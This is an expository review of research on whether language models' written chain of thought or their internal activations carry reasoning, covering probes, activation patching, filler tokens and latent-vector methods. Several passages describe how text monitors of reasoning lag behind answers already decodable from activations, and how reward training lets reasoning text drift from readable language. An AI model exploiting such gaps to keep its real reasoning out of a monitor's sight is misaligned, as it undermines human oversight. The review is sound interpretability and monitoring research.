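A chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its methods takes cases that a hint test marked as unfaithful and checks whether the answer changes when the reasoning text is removed. If it does, the answer causally depends on the text, even if the text omits another cause.

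### Reading the answer before the text gives it

Cutting the text shows when the model can produce its final answer, but the answer may already be present inside the network in a form that a reader of the text can't see. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning:

- a probe, which reads the activations;
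- forced answering, which ends the reasoning early and makes the model choose an option;
- a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads only the text and reports which option it points to, if any. The instructions told the monitor not to solve the question itself.

The comparison used two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The easier questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question had four answer options.

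On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and rose together. To put a number on the difference, the researchers compared how fast each curve rose:

$$P = \text{mean}_t\,\left|\frac{da_{\text{probe}}}{dt} - \frac{da_{\text{monitor}}}{dt}\right|$$

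Here $a$ is accuracy and $t$ is the position in the reasoning. If the probe stays at 90% while the monitor climbs steadily from 40% to 90%, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, then $P$ is 0.5. They call this performativity, meaning that the text reads like a search for an answer that the probe can already decode from the model's activations.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
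|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

$P$ would be 0 if the monitor trailed the probe by the same amount throughout, because the slopes would match, so the measure misses a constant lag. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering did remain somewhat ahead of the monitor. The probes were also trained only on MMLU and were less accurate on the harder questions, so a weaker probe could explain part of the contrast. But forced answering, which needs no probe, shows the same pattern.

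Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. One question asked about the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. At first the probe's top prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model began writing about the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

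The probe could also detect the answer earlier in larger models. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, whereas in the full model it was accurate almost at once.

### Whether the later text is idle

When a probe can read the answer early, software can stop the model once the probe is confident. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 differ from these figures, presumably because the thresholds differ. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

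Most of the later text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answers the model gave. It may still have been useful, and the missing 3% is relevant to that question. In the Python example, a rule that stopped at 90% would have returned the wrong answer. A check that confirms the answer looks useless afterwards, but nobody can tell in advance which checks will find an error.

The corrections in the text seem to be related to uncertainty inside the model. The monitor also marked each step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight. Such steps made up 2.0% of the reasoning in the 215 of 522 MMLU answers where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 5.3% against 9.6%. However, there was no reliable order in time. The probe sometimes shifted before the written reconsideration and sometimes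 after it, and the results changed with the settings of the analysis. These steps are signs that an answer is still open, but these results don't show that writing them changes it.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined chains of thought that gpt-oss-20b wrote on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. In each one, the researchers found a boundary at which the text so far was enough to reproduce the final answer. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted the same share after it. The text after the boundary often included steps in which the model challenged or rechecked its answer, and these steps also had little effect on it.

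Part of this is true by definition, since anything written after a run's answer last changes did not change it. The corruption result also shows that even wrong numbers after that point rarely disturb the answer. That is a little worrying if the later text is supposed to be a check, because a careful procedure should respond to a wrong number when rechecking a sum.

Even on the hard competition problems, the last part of the reasoning has little effect on the final answer. Difficulty seems to affect how late that part begins more than whether it exists. On MMLU, all of the written reasoning may have little effect.

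The written steps also affect the answer more when they depend closely on one another. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) corrupted one kind of step that its detector picked out, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, which is consistent with no effect. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which each step builds closely on earlier ones, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

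Measurements of activations are consistent with this, though they show only a correlation. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured how much a model's activation vectors change from one written token to the next. In a small reasoning model, the changes were larger for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The gap was widest in mathematics and the sciences and small in subjects such as history and law.

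A question that one model can answer only by writing out its reasoning may not require writing from a stronger model. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 already do more steps without writing than their predecessors. The experiments in this section that read activations had to use open-weight models, none of which was among the strongest systems of autumn 2026. If the trend with size continues, the strongest models should write more idle text on any fixed set of questions but still depend on the text for the hardest problems they can solve.

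### Moving activations out of the reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, moved activations between runs instead of only reading them. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. In the source run, the model reasoned step by step, and the researchers saved its residual stream at every token and layer. In the target run, it had to give only the number. They then overwrote one vector in the target run, at the last position of the prompt:

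$$h_{\text{last, target}}^{\ell} \leftarrow h_{i,\text{ source}}^{\ell}$$

The model continued from there. The researchers patched every reasoning token $i$ at about half of the layers, one patch at a time.

Without patching, LLaMA solved 84.6% of the problems when it reasoned in writing and 8.7% when it answered at once. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch into the answer-only run produced the right answer. These included 205 of the 211 problems on which LLaMA's written reasoning had gone wrong. For Qwen, at least one patch produced the right answer on 99.7% of the problems.

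At first sight, this suggests that the activations held the solution although the text had missed it. But the researchers tried a great many patches for each problem. A chain of 150 tokens and 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. If each had an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one would work is

$$1 - (1-p)^{2400},$$

which exceeds 99% even when $p$ is only 0.2%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why the 99.5% says little by itself.

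Success density, the share of patches that worked, is more informative. It was much higher in runs where the written reasoning was correct than in incorrect runs, where it averaged 12.6%. A randomly chosen correct run had a higher success density than a randomly chosen incorrect one 82% of the time. Something in the activations therefore tracked whether the reasoning was correct.

The content of the vector also mattered. For successful patches, the researchers replaced part of the vector with a random direction and kept its length the same:

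$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \left(\alpha\,\hat{h} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat{u}\right)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the original direction, $\hat{u}$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original remains. At $\alpha = 0.5$, 67.0% of the patches still worked. At $\alpha = 0$, which kept only the original vector's length, 20.7% still worked, so about a fifth of the effect needed no information from the reasoning. Any sufficiently disruptive vector could push the model away from its tendency to answer immediately.

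LLaMA was right 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it just gave a number, hardly better than the 8.7% without patching. The useful patches seem mostly to have started the model reasoning again, and few seem to have delivered a finished answer.

In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the model must find the total number of fruits. In its original reasoning, LLaMA multiplied 200 by 0.145 instead of 1.45 and answered 229. The researchers took the layer 13 vector at the word "find" and patched it into the answer-only run. The model then wrote out that 45% of 200 is 90, giving 290 pears and the correct total of 490. The patch may have carried some information about the problem, but the model did the arithmetic in the new written steps.

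Other details fit this reading. Patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, and patches from written results worked 19.2% of the time. The order should have been reversed if the vectors at results were the main store of partial solutions. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), although more of the solution existed by the last quarter. When the model had room to write, patching a single position and layer early in the reasoning recovered up to 80% of the problems. A vector from that early is unlikely to contain the result, but it can contain the plan to work step by step.

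A model often corrects its own mistake when it reasons about a problem again, so one would have to compare these recoveries with a second ordinary attempt before crediting the hidden states with the solution. The study shows that vectors at reasoning positions can control how the model proceeds, but without that comparison it gives only weak evidence that the hidden states hold a right answer when the chain of thought is wrong.

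### Reasoning from the wrong question

Swapping the written reasoning for other text tests whether the particular words matter, or whether any text of the same length would give the network enough room to compute. Sullivan and Koller (October 2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, applied this test to models they had trained themselves. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, some on GSM8K with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, and others on worked solutions.

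For each of 128 problems, they took the model's own answer $y$ to the question $x$ after reasoning $z$. They then replaced $z$ with the reasoning from five other problems of similar length and measured the fall in the probability of $y$:

$$\pi(y \mid x, z) - \pi(y \mid x, z_{\text{other}})$$

The fall averaged about 0.9 in the reward-trained Qwen models, 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama and 0.3 to 0.5 in Gemma, and was positive for every model reported. When the reasoning was cut short, the probability of the final answer rose towards the end of the text in nearly all the models, so their answers were not fixed early.

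The result rules out the idea that the tokens only give the models room to compute. It is weaker evidence that the models follow each step, because the substituted reasoning leads to another problem's answer and small models tend to copy the last answer they see. Swapping in reasoning that stopped before its conclusion would distinguish following the steps from copying the answer. GSM8K is also hard for models of this size. Reward-trained Llama solved only 23% of the problems and Gemma 12%, so causal dependence would be expected from the pattern across easy and hard tasks.

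Rewarding only the answer doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training permits the text to move arbitrarily far from ordinary human language, whereas training on worked examples limits the distance. The proof doesn't show that the text will move away from human language. But in their experiments, when other models had to guess the answer from part of the text without seeing the question, they did worse on texts from reward-trained Llama and Gemma than on texts from models trained on examples. For Qwen, which had little new to learn, there was almost no difference.

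A written chain of thought can lead to the right answer while misdescribing the problem. In one example, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, subtracted $30 and concluded that the grooming cost $70. It used the 100 correctly but mislabelled it, much as the program Levy and colleagues imagined could store shifted numbers and still work.

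### Which of the six tests this evidence reaches

The written chain of thought causally controls the final answer when the task is hard for the model. When researchers changed the answer in Qwen3's reasoning, the model often gave exactly the title they had inserted, and damaging numbers before the commitment boundary often changed the result. On easy questions, the text has little or no causal control, and the internal activations are the better candidate because the answer can already be read from them. But researchers have only read those answers, not replaced them partway through the reasoning, so they have not shown that the activations control the answer in free-form reasoning. An experiment that patched a different early answer into the activations on an easy question, while leaving the text unchanged, would settle whether they do.

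In *Reasoning Theater*, probes that combined the vectors at all the positions written so far reached 88% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, while probes that read one position at a time reached 32%, little better than chance. The answer is therefore not copied forward in the same readable form at every step. It seems to be stored at certain positions, where later attention can retrieve it. This resembles the activity-silent account of how working memory holds information over a delay more than the persistent-firing account, although a single-position probe could also fail because the answer's format changes from position to position.

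The evidence that models use their written reasoning selectively is mixed. Models kept their answers when text after the boundary contained wrong numbers, as they would if an output gate blocked irrelevant content, but they may simply have stopped using the text, right or wrong. Following a wrong final line over correct steps is a clearer failure, because a good gate selects the item the task needs rather than the most recent one. That failure almost disappeared at 32 billion parameters in one study but remained common in another.

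None of these experiments varied how many items the reasoning had to hold at once, so they don't test capacity. Sullivan and Koller add one observation about learning from reward to the evidence from the grid agent that learned to write A and B. Llama and Gemma models trained with reward on the same problems, but from different random seeds, were worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained on examples. Each run seems to have developed some of its own habits for writing things down, which suggests that reward shapes the form of what a model stores. The researchers did not vary which result was worth storing.

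## Replacing the words with filler tokens or with vectors

A model that writes a hundred tokens before its answer can read that text back, but it also gets a hundred more forward passes and a hundred more positions at which to compute and cache results. The benefit of reasoning might come from this extra computation rather than from storing information in text or activations. Reasoning borrowed from other problems ruined the answers of Sullivan and Koller's small models, so those models needed more than extra tokens, but larger models may differ. Researchers test the idea that extra computation is enough by removing the words but keeping some of the computation. They either put meaningless filler tokens where the reasoning would go or feed the model's own output vector back to it as the next input.

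### Text, hidden states or just more computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, turns the disagreement into three hypotheses that predict different results.

| Hypothesis | What carries the reasoning | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Text | the written chain of thought | edits to the text have the strongest effect, and the answer takes shape as the text does |
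| Hidden states | activations that hold intermediate results | the answer often forms before or apart from the text, and changing the activations changes it |
| Computation | nothing in particular | any other way of spending the same computation helps about as much |

Wang's April 2026 position paper argues that researchers should assume by default, though not for every task, that hidden states carry the reasoning. The text hypothesis does not easily explain unfaithful reasoning or answers that a probe can read before they appear in the text. The computation hypothesis explains why more computation helps, but not why particular activations predict a correct answer or why changing them changes the result. Wang also objects that "more computation helped" can describe almost any gain after the fact.

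A similar objection applies to the hidden-state hypothesis, since every effect of the text is also an effect of the activations computed from it. To separate the effects of the text and the activations, an experiment has to change one while preserving the other and keeping the amount of computation equal. Wang proposes six conditions: an unchanged baseline, a targeted edit to the text, a targeted edit to the activations, a matched control for each edit, and a condition that only adds computation.

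Wang then compared methods of each type using equal amounts of computation. On a revised version of GSM8K, methods that work on hidden states beat the next best type by 1.9 points. Text methods did best, by 2.3 points, on a version of HotpotQA in which the answer had to go through a visible search plan. On a set of harder mathematics problems, methods that use computation for repeated attempts and search did best by 3.4 points, and on writing code no type was clearly better. Corrupting the text while protecting the selected activations did 4.9 points less damage than the reverse on the GSM8K problems, but 1.9 points more on HotpotQA.

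These margins are small, and Wang assigned each set of problems to a hypothesis in advance. On HotpotQA, the answer had to go through the plan, so the plan was bound to matter and the result mostly reflects the set-up. The GSM8K result is more informative because the answer did not have to go through either route.

Wang names two findings that would weaken or overturn the verdict. One is a series of experiments matched for computation in which editing the text had more effect than editing the activations. The other is evidence that extra computation alone reproduces the gains that Wang credits to hidden states.

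### Dots in place of reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use the dots. Their main task gives a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of its total is kept. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because both columns of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, whose last digit is 0.

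A network could solve this with six dots, one for each pair of the four numbers. The dot for 10 and 73 collects both numbers by attention and adds them to get 83. In the next layer, it searches for a number that would complete the sum and finds 27. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. The dots are identical as text, but each holds a different partial result in its residual stream.

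Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters on this task. It reached 100% accuracy with dots but only low accuracy without them, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 numbers. In an easier task, matching pairs, the researchers disguised the numbers with a shift that only the last input token reveals. The network can't start matching while it reads the list, and the filler gives it positions to compute in after the shift appears. It reached 94% accuracy with filler.

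The network learned this from training data that contained both dots and written solutions listing the pair sums, which a network can compute in any order. When the written solutions instead resembled ordinary reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the network did not learn to use the dots effectively.

This fits the serial-depth argument, since dots add positions to a pass but no depth. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a very large number of dots, a transformer could not solve some serial problems, such as combining a long sequence of reorderings. Wang cites their experiment as the most direct support for the computation hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about serial computation, and dots add only parallel computation.

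### Filler in large models

By 2026, some large models benefited from filler without any training for it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers, on sums with five to seven nested operations, and on counting the variables in a piece of code. The models had to answer immediately after either the question or a fixed sequence of filler. The filler came in 17 types, including counting from 1 to 100, lists of animals and the word "pause" repeated. The largest gain the paper reports as a general result is 13 points. The table gives accuracy for five of the models, with counting as the filler.

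| Model | Nested sums, no filler | Nested sums, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on the nested sums, but about nine in ten of its outputs contained written reasoning, which the instructions prohibited. The researchers discarded those outputs, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

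The content of the filler mattered a good deal, which would be surprising if filler only gave the model more computation. On multiplication, the filler types that helped Qwen3-235B most with no worked examples in the prompt helped least with ten, and vice versa. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped following the answer format. Position also mattered: repeating "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 points when it came before the question.

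Baherwani and colleagues patched activations in Qwen3-235B as it counted variables, to find where the benefit of filler arises. A list of animals used as filler helped much more than Fibonacci numbers did. They ran the model on the Fibonacci filler and replaced the residual stream at all the filler positions, one layer at a time, with vectors from the run on animals. Patches in layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference between the two fillers. A patch at layer 50 recovered about half, and patches at layer 70 or later recovered nothing.

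The early-layer result is weaker than it sounds, because the residual stream at layer 0 contains little more than the words' input vectors. A patch there is almost the same as swapping the Fibonacci numbers for animals, so it has to work. It is more informative that the patches lose their effect between about layers 30 and 70, presumably because later positions read from the filler in those layers. Patching a single position had no effect, so the useful signal was spread across the whole sequence.

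Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the model always works on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues found that, without worked examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the score was still 60.7%, even though those positions could no longer compute anything about the question. They suggest that the filler may instead change where attention goes or shift the positions of later tokens. But the gain was under four points, and other masks gave different results for different fillers, so this mechanism need not account for the larger gains in other models.

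### Partial results at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined the internals of two models that gain more from filler, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task adds a given number to a fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on it from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, where the model computes the intermediate values from the prompt, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

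Filler tokens rerouted attention in DeepSeek V3. Without them, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention at layer 40 to the question and most of the rest to the instructions and worked examples. With filler, the question's share fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler positions, which attended to the question and to one another.

The researchers read the residual stream at these positions with the logit lens. When the question asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, say tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

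Brauer and colleagues also recovered intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They subtracted the words that the lens shows for every question, summed what remained over layers and positions, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model to guess what the first model was computing. The better of two such judges identified the right values in 82–94% of cases. Part of this success came from context, such as element names among the tokens. On the two-fact sums in DeepSeek V3, the judge's success rate fell from 82% to 36% when it was given only the numbers.

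To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers also copied the dots' cached keys and values from one run to another. The dots are the same in every prompt, so this changes the activations but not the text. They paired 500 questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact. After the copy, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

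Copying can also change one stored number and leave the other alone. For sums of two facts, the researchers chose pairs of questions that shared one fact, and copied the cache only at the 12 positions where the other fact was readable. This produced 93% of the effect of copying all 50 or so positions, and copying the positions where that fact wasn't readable had little effect. The filler therefore stores separate items in separate places, much as stripes do in the brain model. The language model used these stored items for only part of its answer, though. Complete swaps were rare, so it must also have drawn on the question or worked things out again at the answer position.

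This is hard to reconcile with a pure computation hypothesis, because the benefit came with particular contents at particular positions. Filler use also differs from written reasoning. In the equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order of depth as in a single pass without filler, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give an ordinary pass more positions to work with rather than turn it into a step-by-step derivation, though the researchers drew this comparison from one task.

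The results from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 needn't conflict. Filler may have a small effect unrelated to the question, and a larger one in models that have learned to store partial results in the filler tokens.

### Feeding the output vector back

Zhu and colleagues replaced written digits with vectors that held the same digits. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, went further and let the model generate its own vectors. They call the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought".

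1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent phase. At the marker's position, the last layer produces a vector $h_1$.
2. A normal model would turn $h_1$ into probabilities, pick a token and look up that token's input vector. Coconut skips all of this and uses $h_1$ itself as the input at the next position.
3. The model runs a complete forward pass on $h_1$, with attention to the earlier positions, and produces $h_2$. This becomes the next input.
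4. After a fixed number of rounds, another marker closes the latent phase, and the model goes back to writing tokens.

The loop therefore keeps the serial depth that written reasoning provides, and it avoids squeezing the result into one token. Filler does neither.

Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it step by step. At stage $k$, vectors replace the first $k$ written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. Each vector only has to help the model predict what follows, not reproduce the step it replaced. Error signals flow back through the whole loop.

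The loop has a mathematical likeness to a gated memory cell. The residual stream carries its input upwards and adds to it, so, ignoring position information,

$$h_{t+1} = \text{norm}\Big(h_t + \sum_{\ell}\big(a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}\big)\Big)$$

where $a$ and $m$ are what attention and the per-position networks add in each layer, and the norm rescales the result. Apart from the rescaling, this is the LSTM's rule for its stored state with the input gate permanently open. A network could still learn to add little when there is nothing to store, but no separate control makes it do so.

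Coconut's loop is also the closest thing in these models to recurrent activity in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene and Naccache's main objection to comparing a transformer with the brain was its lack of self-sustaining activity, and Coconut supplies a loop that doesn't run through words. But the prefrontal loop keeps a pattern the same through a delay, while Coconut's loop changes the vector by passing it through every layer. The cache can keep an earlier vector if it has to last. The prefrontal loop also runs until something stops it, while Coconut runs for a number of rounds that its designers usually fix.

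Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic questions in which a model has to find a path through a network of linked concepts, most of which don't lead to the answer. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The version trained to write its reasoning often invented links or ended at the wrong concept. Coconut's accuracy rose as vectors replaced more of the written steps. The researchers suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. Coconut remains a standard baseline, including in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026).

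### Whether the vectors' content matters

Better accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what its vectors contain. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, July 2026) tested whether it does, using chess. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions, each with a good move and a five-part explanation. Next, it used Coconut's method to replace the first two parts with four vectors, and then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding legal moves and, among those, better ones. This training raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%.

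Kshirsagar interfered with the four vectors before and after the reward training, using the same 100 chess positions. The table shows the share of legal moves. The final model's score without interference is 58% here rather than 61% because of small differences between runs.

| What happened to the four vectors | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 48% | 58% |
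| one fixed average vector replaced all four | 48% | 58% |
| random vectors of the same length replaced them | 48% | 60% |
| removed | 44% | 57% |
| removed, with padding in their place | 39% | 53% |
| zeros replaced them | 1% | 9% |

The average vector and the random vectors carry no information about the board, yet the model played just as many legal moves with them, so neither version relied on the content of its vectors. A larger test of the final model on 1,000 positions gave the same result, except that removing the vectors now hurt performance by a small but statistically reliable amount. The collapse when zeros replaced the vectors is probably a reaction to an unfamiliar input, which would disrupt the model whatever the vectors normally contain. Kshirsagar concludes that the reward improved the weights and made the model more robust, but did not teach it to use its vectors.

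The test was not very demanding, though. The model could still see the board and still wrote the other three parts of the explanation before it moved, so the vectors didn't have to hold anything. It chose the best move only 9–10% of the time throughout, so there was little sign of reasoning about the position for the vectors to support. The experiment shows that a loop of this kind doesn't necessarily store information. It leaves open whether the vectors matter on a task like ProsQA, where answers improved with more of them. It does weaken Wang's use of Coconut as evidence for hidden states, since the gains from putting reasoning into vectors may come from something other than the vectors' content.

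### Fixed blocks as working memory

*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, May 2026) explicitly discusses the comparison with human working memory. Its method puts a fixed series of memory blocks after the question. Each block is a short run of special tokens, normally two memory tokens between an opening and a closing token. The tokens are filler, since they are the same for every question, but the model has been trained to use them.

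Training has two stages. In the first, the model has one block for each step of a written solution and learns to predict the next step from the blocks so far. It can't see the other written steps, so it has to rely on the blocks and the question. In the second stage, the written steps are removed, and the model gets a fixed number of blocks, eight in the main analysis, and learns to give the final answer after each one.

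The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on a large set of similar problems.

| Model | Answer at once | Coconut | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.9% | 36.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

The blocks beat Coconut at every size, even though the model reads them all in a single pass and so gets no extra serial depth. Adding more stages of vectors didn't help Coconut. Many of these problems probably need no more dependent steps than the model's layers can provide in one pass, and Coconut may be harder to train. Llama 3.2 1B also started its answer sooner with blocks, after 16 milliseconds, compared with 108 with Coconut and 420 with written reasoning.

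Written reasoning still helped most. The blocks produced about three quarters of its gain in the two smaller models, but only about 40% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Room to compute, as long as the model has been trained to use it, therefore explains a good part of the benefit on these problems, but not all of it.

The evidence that the blocks store anything is indirect. Before training, their vectors were nearly the same for every question, and afterwards they differed between questions and between blocks. This shows that the blocks carry information about the question. Showing that the answer depends on that information would require copying a block's cached vectors from one question to another, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots. Accuracy after the second stage also stayed about the same over a wide range of numbers and sizes of blocks. If each block held one partial result, removing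 blocks should have lowered accuracy.

### The replacements and the six tests

| Test | Filler tokens | Coconut's vectors | Memory blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding over a delay | passes, within one pass | not shown | not shown |
| Selective storage | in part | not shown | not shown |
| Selective use | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Limited capacity | not shown | not shown | not shown |
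| Causal control | passes in part | fails in the chess model | not shown |
| Storage learned from reward | no sign of it | no sign of it | not tried |

Filler passes the delay test because the first fact stays available at early positions while the model recalls the second and adds them. When the filler is part of the prompt, this all happens in one forward pass, so the delay spans positions and layers, not time. Filler only partly passes the tests for selective storage and causal control. The two facts occupy different positions and researchers could change one alone, but no task included information the model had to keep out of storage. Copied contents made the answer that matched them much more likely, but that answer rarely replaced the model's own.

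The chess result is one failure in one model, and a harder task might reverse it. Coconut's vectors stay in the cache, and the loop could carry a value from round to round, but none of these results shows that a value inserted in one round affects an answer several rounds later.

Reinforcement learning has so far done little for either kind of replacement. Baherwani and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication and let the model choose its own filler. Only the answer tokens received credit, but the gradient could still change the choice of filler. The model came to strongly favor certain fillers and got better at multiplying. On 10,000 test problems, it then scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with no filler, a difference well within chance, so the training had improved its multiplication but not its use of filler.

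In the chess model, training with reward had no alternative vectors to compare. Kshirsagar therefore tried a version that picked a random likely token at each of the four positions and fed its input vector back, so that reward could influence the choice. Over the same number of training steps, legal moves rose from 44% to 50%, below the 61% reached by the version without random choices. Aichberger and Hochreiter trained their blocks only on worked solutions and correct answers, and left the use of reward in the second stage to future work.
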